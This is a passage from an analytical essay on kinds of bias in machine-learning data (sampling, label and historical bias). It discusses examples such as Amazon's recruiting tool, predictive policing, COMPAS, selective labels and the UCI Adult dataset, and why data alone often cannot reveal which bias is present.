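The figure has since doubled. Lake (2026), in *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026*, counts 55 women, up from 7.4% of the list in 2020. A page of 20 pictures that matched the list would have shown one woman in 2018 and would show about two today. If nobody had updated the 2018 pictures, they would now have sampling bias because the population has changed. An updated page would not have that bias, but about 18 of its 20 pictures would still show men, and people who object to that are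 objecting to historical bias.

The accurate share also depends on which chief executives are counted. Women run 6.8% of the Global 500, the equivalent worldwide list, according to Fortune (2026). Neither list includes smaller companies. When Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson examined real search results in 2015, they found a smaller share of women among the "CEO" pictures than among American chief executives in general. So critics could have objected to the results then simply because they were inaccurate.

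A page with ten women out of 20 would mislead someone who wants to know what proportion of the biggest companies are run by women, but a teacher who wants pictures for a lesson about careers may prefer it. Suresh and Guttag mostly have uses like the teacher's in mind. They associate historical bias with *representational harm*, such as reinforcing a stereotype, rather than *allocative harm*, which means withholding something like a job or a loan.

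Suresh and Guttag's 2021 example is the *word embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program calculates the numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so researchers can measure how close "nurse" is to "woman". In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan compared these distances with employment statistics and found that the closer an occupation's name was to words for women, the larger the share of women in it tended to be. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2018 study by Nikhil Garg and colleagues in which embeddings made from one decade's text reflected that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities.

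Historians can use embeddings made from old newspapers to study attitudes that no survey recorded, and adjusting the numbers to remove the stereotypes would destroy that evidence. In translation, though, stereotypes can cause errors. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a program that translates a sentence about a nurse into English may have to choose. Suppose 90% of the nurses in its training text are women. If the program always picks the more likely pronoun, it will be right nine times out of ten, but it will call every nurse "she". The increase from 90% to 100% comes from the program's rule for choosing, not from the text.

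### A correct pay record

The main objection to the idea of historical bias is that such data are accurate, so any fault must lie in the world or in how people use the data. A payroll file from a hypothetical company can test this objection. The company employs 100 women and 100 men who do the same job equally well. It pays every woman $45,000 and every man $50,000 because its managers have always made women lower offers. The file lists every employee, and every figure is correct.

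| Use of the file | Result | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a pay gap | Women earn 10% less than men | Nothing |
| Setting pay for new recruits | Offers of $45,000 to women and $50,000 to men | The women's offers are $5,000 too low for the work |
| Deciding how much to lend, at four times income | Loans of $180,000 to women and $200,000 to men | The incomes are correct, but unfair pay caused the difference |

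For the first use, the objection is right. If an analyst "corrected" the women's pay to $50,000, she would destroy the proof that the company had underpaid them. Unlike fixing a mistaken record, which helps everyone who wants the truth, altering an accurate one helps some users and harms others.

The file is a poor guide for setting salaries because that use treats past pay as a measure of what the work is worth. The women's pay is recorded correctly but understates the value of their work. This is label bias, so we don't need a third kind of bias to explain it. The example does show how an old injustice can spread to people who had no part in it. If each worker moves to a new employer who adds 5% to their previous pay, the women will get $47,250 and the men $52,500. The gap will have grown by $250, although the new employer applied the same rule to everybody.

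The loan is the hard case because the lender wants to know how much people can repay, and a woman who earns $45,000 can repay less than a man who earns $50,000. Better measurement would confirm the difference. If the lender does anything wrong, it is using an accurate forecast to put women at a second disadvantage for having been underpaid. Historical bias seems to be a distinct kind of bias only in cases like this one.

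The objection therefore shows that an unjust origin is not in itself a defect in data. But it doesn't follow that calling such data "biased" is always a mistake, because on the relational view every charge of bias is about data together with a use.

The payroll also helps explain why Suresh and Guttag moved historical bias in their formal model from the measurement functions *r* and *t* to the population's distribution of X and Y. Each version fits a different choice of Y. If Y is what a woman ought to earn, the discrimination happens between Y and the record, which is the step *t* represents. If Y is what she does earn, *t* is perfect and the injustice is already in Y. The revised version agrees with their definition, but it describes historical bias as "inherent problems" with a distribution, and the notation cannot express what makes a distribution a problem.

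### "What you see is what you get" and "we're all equal"

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) makes this choice explicit in its theory. Its *construct space* describes people by the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use. A college might care about grit, or perseverance towards a goal. Its *observed space* describes the same people by what somebody can record, such as their answers to a questionnaire about grit. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone trying to decide fairly must assume something about it.

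One assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the real differences between people. There is some mapping f from the construct space to the observed space such that, for every two people p and q,

|d(p, q) − d′(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ε.

Here d is how far apart the two people really are, d′ is how far apart their records are, and ε is a small number such as 0.01.

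The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of ability in the construct space. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is below ε, which means that people in one group would need to move only slightly, on average, to match the other group's distribution. Individuals within a group can still differ by any amount.

Suppose two groups of applicants average 60 and 50 on an admissions test. A college can use the scores as they are or add ten points to each score in the lower-scoring group. The table shows what each policy does in three possible worlds that all produce these scores.

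| Real average ability | Scores at face value | Ten points added |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | Correct | Favours the lower-scoring group by 10 |
| 60 and 60 | Penalises the lower-scoring group by 10 | Correct |
| 60 and 56 | Penalises the lower-scoring group by 6 | Favours the lower-scoring group by 4 |

The ten-point gap reflects a real difference between the applicants under "what you see is what you get", but is entirely bias under "we're all equal". *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies the same assumptions to the grades students received and the grades they should have received, and concludes that the assumptions contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both assumptions can also be false, as in the last row. Friedler and colleagues allow for this when they define *structural bias* as a distortion that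 is greater between groups than within them, which can widen an existing gap. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

They also prove that each assumption supports a different remedy. If the records are faithful, a rule that treats similar records alike will also treat similar people alike. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them equal results will not discriminate, but if their abilities differ, the same rule will disadvantage the better-performing group. A researcher who reports that an algorithm passed or failed a fairness test has therefore usually adopted one of these assumptions about the construct space, often without saying so.

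Friedler and colleagues add that "we're all equal" has a second reading. In this reading, the groups may not be equal today, but the college should treat them as equal because the gap comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their local schools. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

That is convenient for proofs but conflates two different complaints. On the first reading, the test scores are wrong, which is a charge of label or measurement bias that a better test could settle. On the second, the scores may be accurate, but the college should still not hold them against the applicant. This is a charge of historical bias, and improving the test would not resolve it. If the college instead decides to look for potential at birth rather than readiness at 18, the same scores become a poor measure of what it wants, and the moral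 complaint becomes a measurement problem. Friedler and colleagues connect this to the economist John Roemer's question of when in a person's life society should equalize opportunity.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) offers an account of what could be wrong with the lender's decision. She distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. Managers who underrate women in performance reviews cause the first kind, while underfunded schools cause the second, because their pupils actually have fewer skills as a result. Better data collection can reduce only the first kind.

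Hellman argues that people have a moral reason not to *compound* an injustice. Someone compounds an injustice when she makes its harm worse and takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as her reason for acting. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) retells her example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. This adds to the harm of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the competitor's resulting weakness, was a reason for opening there.

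Hellman's main case is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that wants accurate prices will charge Amy more. The forecast is sound, but it makes Amy pay more because of violence that somebody else committed. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the ordinary rate and suggests spreading the extra cost across all customers. Suppose one customer in 100 is an abuse victim whose expected claims justify a premium of $600, while everyone else's justify $300. Charging everyone $303 would cover the expected claims. The increase is small, but if only one insurer adopted it, customers could leave for a rival charging $300, so Hellman says a law may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against domestic violence victims.

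Another of her cases shows why removing one variable affected by discrimination may achieve little. Employers have discriminated against Darnell because of his race, so his salary is low. A lender that knows this stops using income and lets a program find other predictors of repayment. The program finds credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have harmed Darnell in all three respects. For instance, a low salary makes it harder to pay bills on time, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

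Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. For example, a woman may leave an abusive partner even if he is abusive because somebody once abused him. In hiring, Hellman accepts that the principle might help only candidates who fall just short of their competitors. She also argues that employers who can't know whether injustice caused a particular applicant's lack of skills have to act on the best evidence they have, and that weaker evidence of injustice gives them a weaker reason not to compound it.

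Her critics mostly agree that something is wrong in these cases but explain it differently. Eidelson points out that Amy and Darnell are already worse off than other people through no fault of their own. Many people think this alone makes it objectionable to add to their burdens, whatever caused the disadvantage. Two loan applicants might have the same low pay, one because of discrimination and the other because of a long illness. If what matters is how badly off they are, their claims on the lender look similar. Hellman is less confident that people should avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice, but she doesn't rule it out.

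Amy's case is harder to explain in Eidelson's way if she is rich. She might then be better off than most of the insurer's customers, yet charging her extra for her partner's violence still seems wrong. Eidelson could answer that the abuse itself makes her badly off, but that answer gives the earlier wrong much of the importance that Hellman claims for it. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus University, also finds Hellman's idea intuitively appealing, but his *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* identifies several problems with how she formulates the duty and proposes amendments.

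Eidelson's own explanation is based on the future effects of selection rather than past injustice. When disadvantage correlates with race or sex, it feeds stereotypes, isolates people and discourages them from acquiring skills that employers won't expect them to have. Accurate selection tends to reproduce this pattern, which is a reason to limit such selection even if the pattern didn't arise from injustice. Eidelson's and Hellman's theories can therefore lead to different conclusions. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, and Eidelson can object to it, but Hellman's principle doesn't apply because no injustice made women shorter. But if a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of its new Black borrowers lost their homes, the pattern of disadvantage might get worse, and Eidelson's argument would then support the stricter rules.

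Neither theory depends on the data being biased. Eidelson distinguishes forces that "bias the data" from forces that bias the facts, which the data may then record accurately. He adds that his objection would still apply if an all-knowing employer picked the people who would perform best. Since that employer would need no data, the objection is hard to describe as one about data. In Hellman's view, data increase the scale of the problem, because old injustices can affect far more decisions when employers and lenders everywhere consult records of the effects.

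### Amazon's recruiting tool

People often cite a recruiting program that Amazon built and abandoned as a real example of historical bias. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014. It created 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The program rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

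Amazon made the program neutral towards those terms, but it had no guarantee that the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the program's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates.

Dastin attributes the problem to training on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* treats the episode as an example of AI entrenching existing human biases. But if the models learned to tell successful applicants from unsuccessful ones, a shortage of women alone would not produce the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, the company hired one in ten of each, and a fifth of the women had the word "women's" on their résumés. Chance aside, the company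 would have hired two of those 20 women, also one in ten, so the word would not predict whether an applicant was hired. If the company had hired only one woman in 20, the word would have predicted rejection, and a model could have learned to penalise it.

In that second version, the labels are past hiring decisions. People class them as historical because they accurately record what recruiters decided. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), for instance, refers to historical biases "encoded in past decisions" and lists them separately from measurement errors. But Amazon wanted to find talented people, not to predict its recruiters' decisions, so any unfair rejection was a wrong label, like applicant B's in the hiring example. "Label bias" is the better description, and Hellman's account supports it, since she counts sexist performance reviews as injustice that makes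 data inaccurate.

A different design could have produced the penalty without any unfair decisions. Dastin says the team wanted a program that could crawl the web for people worth recruiting. Suppose it searched for résumés that resembled those of the 100 people hired in the first version, 90 men and ten women. If a fifth of the women used the word "women's", it would appear on 2% of those résumés. If half the people on the web were women, and the same share of them used the word, it would appear on 10% of the résumés there. A program looking for resemblance would therefore count the word against a candidate. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman reads the case in roughly this way, as a search for people like the existing workforce. The fault would then be closer to sampling bias, because past hires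 were a poor sample of the people who could do the job.

This would be historical bias in the strict sense only if Amazon had measured job performance correctly and women really had performed worse because of earlier injustice. Nobody in Dastin's report says so. He also doesn't report what the models were learning to predict, so we can't tell whether this was label bias or sampling bias. The program may not be a good example of any kind of bias, because his sources also say that it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and that its results were close to random.

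## Why the data alone often cannot show which bias they have

Even a full copy of Amazon's data might not have shown which kind of bias its recruiting program had, because different histories can produce identical records.

### One file, four histories

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and labels 50% of A and 30% of B as qualified. Assume the figures for A are correct. The figures for B could have come about in at least four ways.

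| History | What happened | Members of B really qualified | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 1,400 members of B applied, half of them qualified. All 700 unqualified people entered the file but only 300 of the 700 qualified ones, so qualified people entered at 3/7 the rate of others | 50% | Count each qualified record as 7/3 of a person |
| Mislabelling | 500 of the 1,000 were qualified, but an assessor marked 200 of them (40%) unqualified | 50% | Reassess people and correct the labels |
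| Denied training | The only local college refused to train most members of B | 30% | Select for something else, such as ability to learn the job, or provide the training |
| Harmless difference | Most members of B are halfway through a course that most members of A have finished | 30% | None |

Every history produces an identical file, with 300 records marked "qualified" and 700 marked "unqualified". An analyst who has only the group and the label therefore can't tell the histories apart by any method.

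A remedy for the wrong bias can do harm. Weighting the 300 qualified records by 7/3 makes them count as 700, which restores the true rate of 50% if the cause was undersampling. If the cause was mislabelling, the weights also produce 50%, but 200 qualified people are still marked unqualified, and a model trained on the file would learn to reject others like them. If the college had refused to train B, the weights would lead the company to expect 500 in every 1,000 members of B to be able to do the job, when only 300 could. If the cause was undersampling, reassessing everyone would be harmless but useless, since the labels are already right.

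The cases of denied training and harmless difference have the same causal structure. In both, members of B have had less training, so fewer of them are qualified. The cases differ only in whether we object to the reason they had less training. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) includes this judgement in a formal definition. It calls a variable *resolving* if group membership influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". If training is a resolving variable, a gap that arises through training is not discrimination. Because the causal diagram is the same in both cases, somebody has to decide whether to accept the influence of group membership on training.

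### "No fair lunch"

Jones and Glocker argue more generally that, for any training dataset, one can usually construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well, and that a method that is right under one of them will be wrong under another. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem, after the "no free lunch" theorems, which rule out a model that performs perfectly in every possible setting.

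They work with medical images, which show signs of disease, x_Z, and signs of the patient's group, x_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A),

so that once a model has the signs of disease, the signs of group don't help it predict the label y. Three mechanisms can break this condition:

- **Presentation:** the disease looks different in different groups, for example because hospitals in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage.
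- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group, for example because its members have worse access to healthcare.
- **Annotation:** the labelling differs, for example because software reads diagnoses from reports in two languages and makes more mistakes in one of them.

These mechanisms don't correspond neatly to sampling, label and historical bias. Mislabelling is an annotation disparity, but the other three histories appear as a prevalence disparity, because each leaves the file with a smaller share of qualified people in B. Jones and Glocker therefore want an expert to draw the causal diagram and decide which pathways are fair. A model should keep the information that comes through fair pathways and ignore the rest.

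The remedy depends on which bias the data have, as a dispute about chest X-rays shows. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that programs trained on three large collections wrongly reported "no finding" more often for patients from underserved groups, and concluded that the programs underdiagnosed them. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the groups also differed in age and in how common disease was. In one collection, 9% of the scans of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% for those under 40. Developers can correct for such differences by reweighting the data or adjusting the program's cut-offs. But if doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, the best and perhaps only remedy would be to relabel the images.

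The test results couldn't show which it was, because the test images were a random part of the same collections. Suppose mislabelling was the cause in the file of applicants. A perfect model would call 500 members of B qualified, but 200 of those answers would contradict the file's labels and be counted as mistakes. The model would seem 100% accurate for A and 80% accurate for B, while one that copied the assessor's errors would score 100% for both. Bernhardt and colleagues argue only that this kind of test can't show whether the X-ray programs were fair.

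### What more columns can reveal

A real dataset would have columns besides group and label, and these sometimes help identify the bias. In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues start with an imaginary fair world and work out what traces different biases would leave in the data. In their model, a person's chance of being mislabelled (label bias) or left out (selection bias) depends only on their group and true label.

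Suppose the applicants also took a test, and a third of each group scored low, a third in the middle and a third high. Suppose too that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, regardless of group. The table shows the percentage marked "qualified".

| Test score | Group A | Group B, undersampled | Group B, mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 30% |
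| High | 90% | 79% | 54% |

Mislabelling multiplies each percentage by 0.6, while undersampling multiplies the odds, the number of qualified people for each unqualified one, by 3/7. Both give an overall rate of 30%, but they give different percentages among high scorers. If B had been short of training, and the test picked this up, B would have more low scorers but the percentages in each row would match A's, whether or not the shortage was harmless.

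Favier and colleagues prove that, if people with the same features really are equally likely to qualify, label bias must leave a straight-line relationship between the two groups' percentages, and selection bias must leave proportional odds. (They call the starting assumption "we're all equal", although it is not the assumption that Friedler and colleagues gave that name.)

They also consider a fair world in which the two groups have the same overall rate of qualification. Selection bias can then explain any gap. The data can't even show which group's selection was biased, since the file would look the same if only 30% of both groups were qualified and qualified members of A had entered it at 7/3 the rate of others. Label bias is easier to rule out. If 90% of high scorers in B are marked qualified, and labels are right more often than wrong, the assessor can have missed at most 10% of B's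 qualified members. The true rate for B is then at most 0.30/0.90 = 33%, so mislabelling can't have reduced a true rate of 50% to the recorded 30%.

These tests are reliable only if mistakes depend solely on group and true label. An assessor who overlooked 55% of the qualified low scorers in group B, 40% of the qualified middle scorers and 12% of the qualified top scorers would produce the same percentages as those in the undersampling column. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not fit their model. Even when a dataset passes one of their tests, many different biasing processes remain possible.

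Their results also count against the common repair of forcing a model to approve both groups at the same rate. Undersampling removes mostly high scorers, so 44% of the remaining records for B are low scorers and only 23% are high scorers. A correct model would predict an average rate of 41% for these people and 50% for A. Closing that gap would make the model overrate B, even though the two groups are equally qualified outside the dataset.

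Another standard repair, *reweighing*, weights the records until both groups have the same share of positive labels. Favier and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming selection bias, and that it gives the correct result only if the overall share of positives was already right. In our file, 800 of the 2,000 applicants are marked qualified, so reweighing would set both groups to 40% instead of the correct 50%. In the researchers' simulations, reweighing also did worse against selection bias than they expected, and they could only guess why.

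*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a case where even the extra columns help little. The best score for predicting who repays a loan directly uses a person's group in one imaginary world, and uses only wealth, which differs between groups, in another. The groups, scores and repayments have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no test based on them can distinguish profiling by group from reliance on wealth. Kilbertus and colleagues note that this requires the effects to balance in a way that causal researchers often assume does not happen, though they argue that it can arise naturally when people design predictors.

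### Simpson's paradox and fairness measures

The figures of 50% and 30% could also describe offers from a university. Suppose 1,000 members of each group apply, and one department admits 60% of its applicants from each group while another admits 20%. If 750 members of A and 250 of B apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, A gets 450 + 50 = 500 offers and B gets 150 + 150 = 300. The university seems to favour A, although neither department does.

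*Simpson's paradox* occurs when a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. The best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men overall. But women did slightly better than men once analysts accounted for the departments they had applied to.

In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) attribute the paradox to sampling bias, because gender influenced which departments people applied to. They warn that it can appear whenever a trait such as gender or race affects how people enter a dataset. Kilbertus and colleagues use department choice in the same case as an example of a resolving variable. But if teachers had steered women away from the departments with the most places, the figures for each department would look just as fair, and fewer people would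 accept department choice as a nondiscriminatory explanation.

Hinnefeld and colleagues also tested six common fairness measures on data about 129,993 Americans, with a score for how likely each person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They counted 12% of the Black people and 54% of the white people as likely to sign up, and treated that difference as the truth. They then added sampling bias, label bias or both, and trained a model on each version. All six measures showed significant bias even in the version with no added bias, and adding label bias barely changed most of them.

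They call choosing a fairness measure a "chicken-and-egg problem", since an analyst needs to know the bias to choose the measure that would detect it. Their own experiment has a version of this problem, because the original scores came from another model and the difference they treated as the truth may itself have been biased.

### Arrest records

Arrest data has all three kinds of bias. Police don't hear about every crime, so their records are an incomplete sample. Programs that predict whether someone will reoffend are usually trained on rearrests, which are not the same as new offences. If a neighbourhood really has more crime, past injustice may be part of the reason.

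The same missing fact can even count as two kinds of bias. An undetected burglary is a missing record in a file of crimes, but a wrong label in a file of people released from prison, where the burglar appears as someone who didn't reoffend.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The study then combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's, and estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across Oakland.

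The researchers fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, to see where it would have sent extra patrols each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added those crimes to the data, and the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the places it had already chosen.

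The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use predictions that any police force had received. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said that it didn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replies that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. She defends the assumption that people commit drug crimes near home by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. She adds that the feedback loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That seems right, but the loop's strength depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers assumed.

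Drug arrests may be a poor guide to other arrests. Some researchers regard arrests for violence as much more reliable, because police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues checked this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender, the opposite of the gap people usually worry about.

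Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders was due to Simpson's paradox. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. A program trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending for the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

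The database can't show why arrest rates were lower in places with more Black offenders. Police may have put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrusted the police may have been less willing to help them. Cities may also have recorded crimes differently. The database also contains only crimes that police knew about, and a national survey suggests that victims reported two in five violent crimes in 2019. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate the bias from this database alone.

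An analyst can still ask how much a given amount of hidden crime would matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Among white defendants whom police arrested again, the tool had rated 48% as low-risk.

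Suppose that police rearrested 400 of 1,000 white defendants, that the tool had missed 192 of those 400 by rating them as low-risk, and that another 120 defendants reoffended without being caught. If the tool had rated all 120 as low-risk, it missed 312 of 520 reoffenders, or 60%. If it had rated them all as high-risk, it missed only 192 of 520, or 37%. The file doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. The researchers found that if white defendants really reoffended as often as the records showed Black defendants doing, the racial gaps in error rates would in most cases be larger than ProPublica had reported. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed no false arrests and accurate records for Black defendants.

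### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn whether the loan applicants it rejects would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcome enters the data.

Suppose a bank lends to 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The groups look equally reliable in the bank's data, but the data don't include whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. If we assume nothing about them, the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 72% to 92% in A and from 36% to 96% in B. The range is wider for B because the bank rejected more of its applicants.

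*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting ranges of this kind instead of a single figure. The paper points out that a lender can also change the outcomes it does observe. If the lender charges B higher interest, more borrowers from B may default, and the accurate record of those defaults will then seem to justify the lender's caution. This resembles denied training, except that the company using the data caused the difference.

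Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Every dataset had at least one of three problems, and about 60% had all three: a poor proxy for a label, missing cases or outcomes, or outcomes that the decision-maker's own policies had influenced. Even modest amounts of bias often made the range of possible results too wide to be useful. Measures that only compare how often a model approves each group were the least sensitive to bias, while measures of how often its predictions come true were the most sensitive.

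### Evidence from outside the dataset

To tell the four histories apart, an analyst needs facts that the file doesn't contain.

| Check | Undersampling | Mislabelling | Denied training | Harmless difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole of B that is qualified | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Members of B missing from the file | 400, all qualified | None | None | None |
| "Unqualified" members of B who pass a reliable retest | None | 200 of 700 | None | None |
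| Reason B had less training | Does not apply | Does not apply | The college refused them | They haven't finished the course |

A population benchmark, such as a census, a register or a good survey, can provide the first row, as the health survey did for drug use in Oakland. Benchmarks have their own errors, since some people hide their drug use from health surveys, but Lum and Isaac argue that people have much more reason to hide it from the police. An outside sample can help even without labels. Favier and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which most fairness methods failed under selection bias, but one that measured the gap between groups on an unbiased, unlabelled sample still worked.

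The company could follow up missing cases by contacting people who applied but don't appear in the file. A bank could lend small amounts to a random selection of the applicants it would normally reject, and see how many repay. Such follow-up costs money, and a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to collect better data.

**Independent remeasurement.** Even a small retest can reveal labelling errors. If the assessor had mislabelled 200 of the 700 "unqualified" members of B, a reliable retest of ten of the 700, chosen at random, would find at least one mistake about 97% of the time. The new test must not have the same fault as the old one, so asking the same assessor to look again would be of little use. Checking arrest records against convictions would have the same problem, because police have to detect a crime before a court can convict anyone of it.

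Only someone who knows how the college treated members of B can tell whether they were denied training or the difference is harmless. Admission rules, old correspondence and interviews with former applicants might help, but some cases will still be disputed. If the college admitted anyone who could pay, and most members of B couldn't afford the fee, people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the fee was unjust.

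## Reused and scraped datasets

The four histories of the applicants' file differ in how the file was made, but reuse can also introduce bias. Moving a dataset to a new purpose, place or time can make it biased for that use, even long after it was made and with every record unchanged. The tram form, for example, gives the right figure for people who fill in forms but the wrong one for the town.

Sometimes a dataset is obviously unsuited to a new use. Ciston (2025) points out in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* that infrared photographs of faces record heat but not eye colour, and nobody is likely to use them to study eye colour. The problem is harder to notice when a dataset seems to have all the necessary columns, as in the table that fairness researchers have relied on most.

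### The 1994 income data

For their experiments on label bias, Li and colleagues used UCI Adult, a set of income records that Ron Kohavi and Barry Becker published in 1996. It describes 48,842 Americans, and its 14 features include age, sex and race, which made it convenient for research on discrimination. By 2021, more than 300 papers on fairness had used it.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the table to the Current Population Survey by matching its columns against Census Bureau records, since its documentation mentioned only a "1994 Census database". They then rebuilt the table with each person's exact income, where the original had recorded only whether it was above $50,000. This let them see how unusual that cut-off was.

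| Group | Share earning no more than $50,000 in 1994 | Accuracy of a standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

For Black people and women, the model beats a program that always answers "no" by only three or four points, compared with nine for the whole population. This is true even though these groups have the best results in the last column.

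Ding and colleagues varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and tested three well-known methods of achieving *demographic parity*, which means that a model predicts an income above the cut-off for equal shares of each group. The methods reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, which was close to the median income, than near $50,000. This may be because the gap between groups was larger at the lower cut-off. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another earn more than $25,000, while 25% and 12% earn more than $50,000. An otherwise perfect model could equalise the shares by wrongly placing some of the second group above the cut-off. It would have to misjudge 20% of that group at the lower cut-off, but only 13% at the higher one.

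The cut-off also affected how compatible two fairness goals were. With one of the three methods, raising the cut-off widened the gap between groups in the share of actual high earners the model found. At the highest cut-offs, so few people counted as high earners that the researchers could hardly compare the methods on this measure.

UCI Adult is a poor sample for judging which fairness method works best across prediction tasks, because it represents only one task, with an extreme income cut-off. This doesn't make the 1994 records a poor sample of American incomes.

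The label's meaning has also changed. About 24% of workers in the old table earned more than $50,000, compared with about 37% in the replacement data that Ding and colleagues built for 2018, partly because inflation had made $50,000 worth much less.

The replacement covers every state, so the researchers could also test models in states other than the one they were trained on. A model adjusted to treat Black and white people equally in one state often stopped doing so in another, and the results could shift in either direction. Testing on later years had less effect. When the researchers trained models on 2014 data and tested them on later years up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the gap between groups barely changed.

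That gap was wider with newer and more plentiful data. A model trained on the rebuilt 1994 table correctly identified 58.0% of the white high earners and 46.5% of the Black ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. A model trained on about 1.6 million records from 2018 identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a difference of 14.8 points.

Researchers have kept using UCI Adult even though a replacement exists. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes UCI Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset as a de facto benchmark, and it includes all three despite their known problems, along with the replacement. Ciston thinks people may keep using harmful datasets because they are standard in a field or the easiest to get.

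### Name that dataset

Reuse would be safer if a dataset represented the world well enough to suit almost any purpose. Many builders of image collections have aimed for this, and Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested whether those builders had succeeded. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and trained a simple program to name the collection each image came from. The program was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. On close-ups of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection favoured cars seen from the side, and another had many racing cars.

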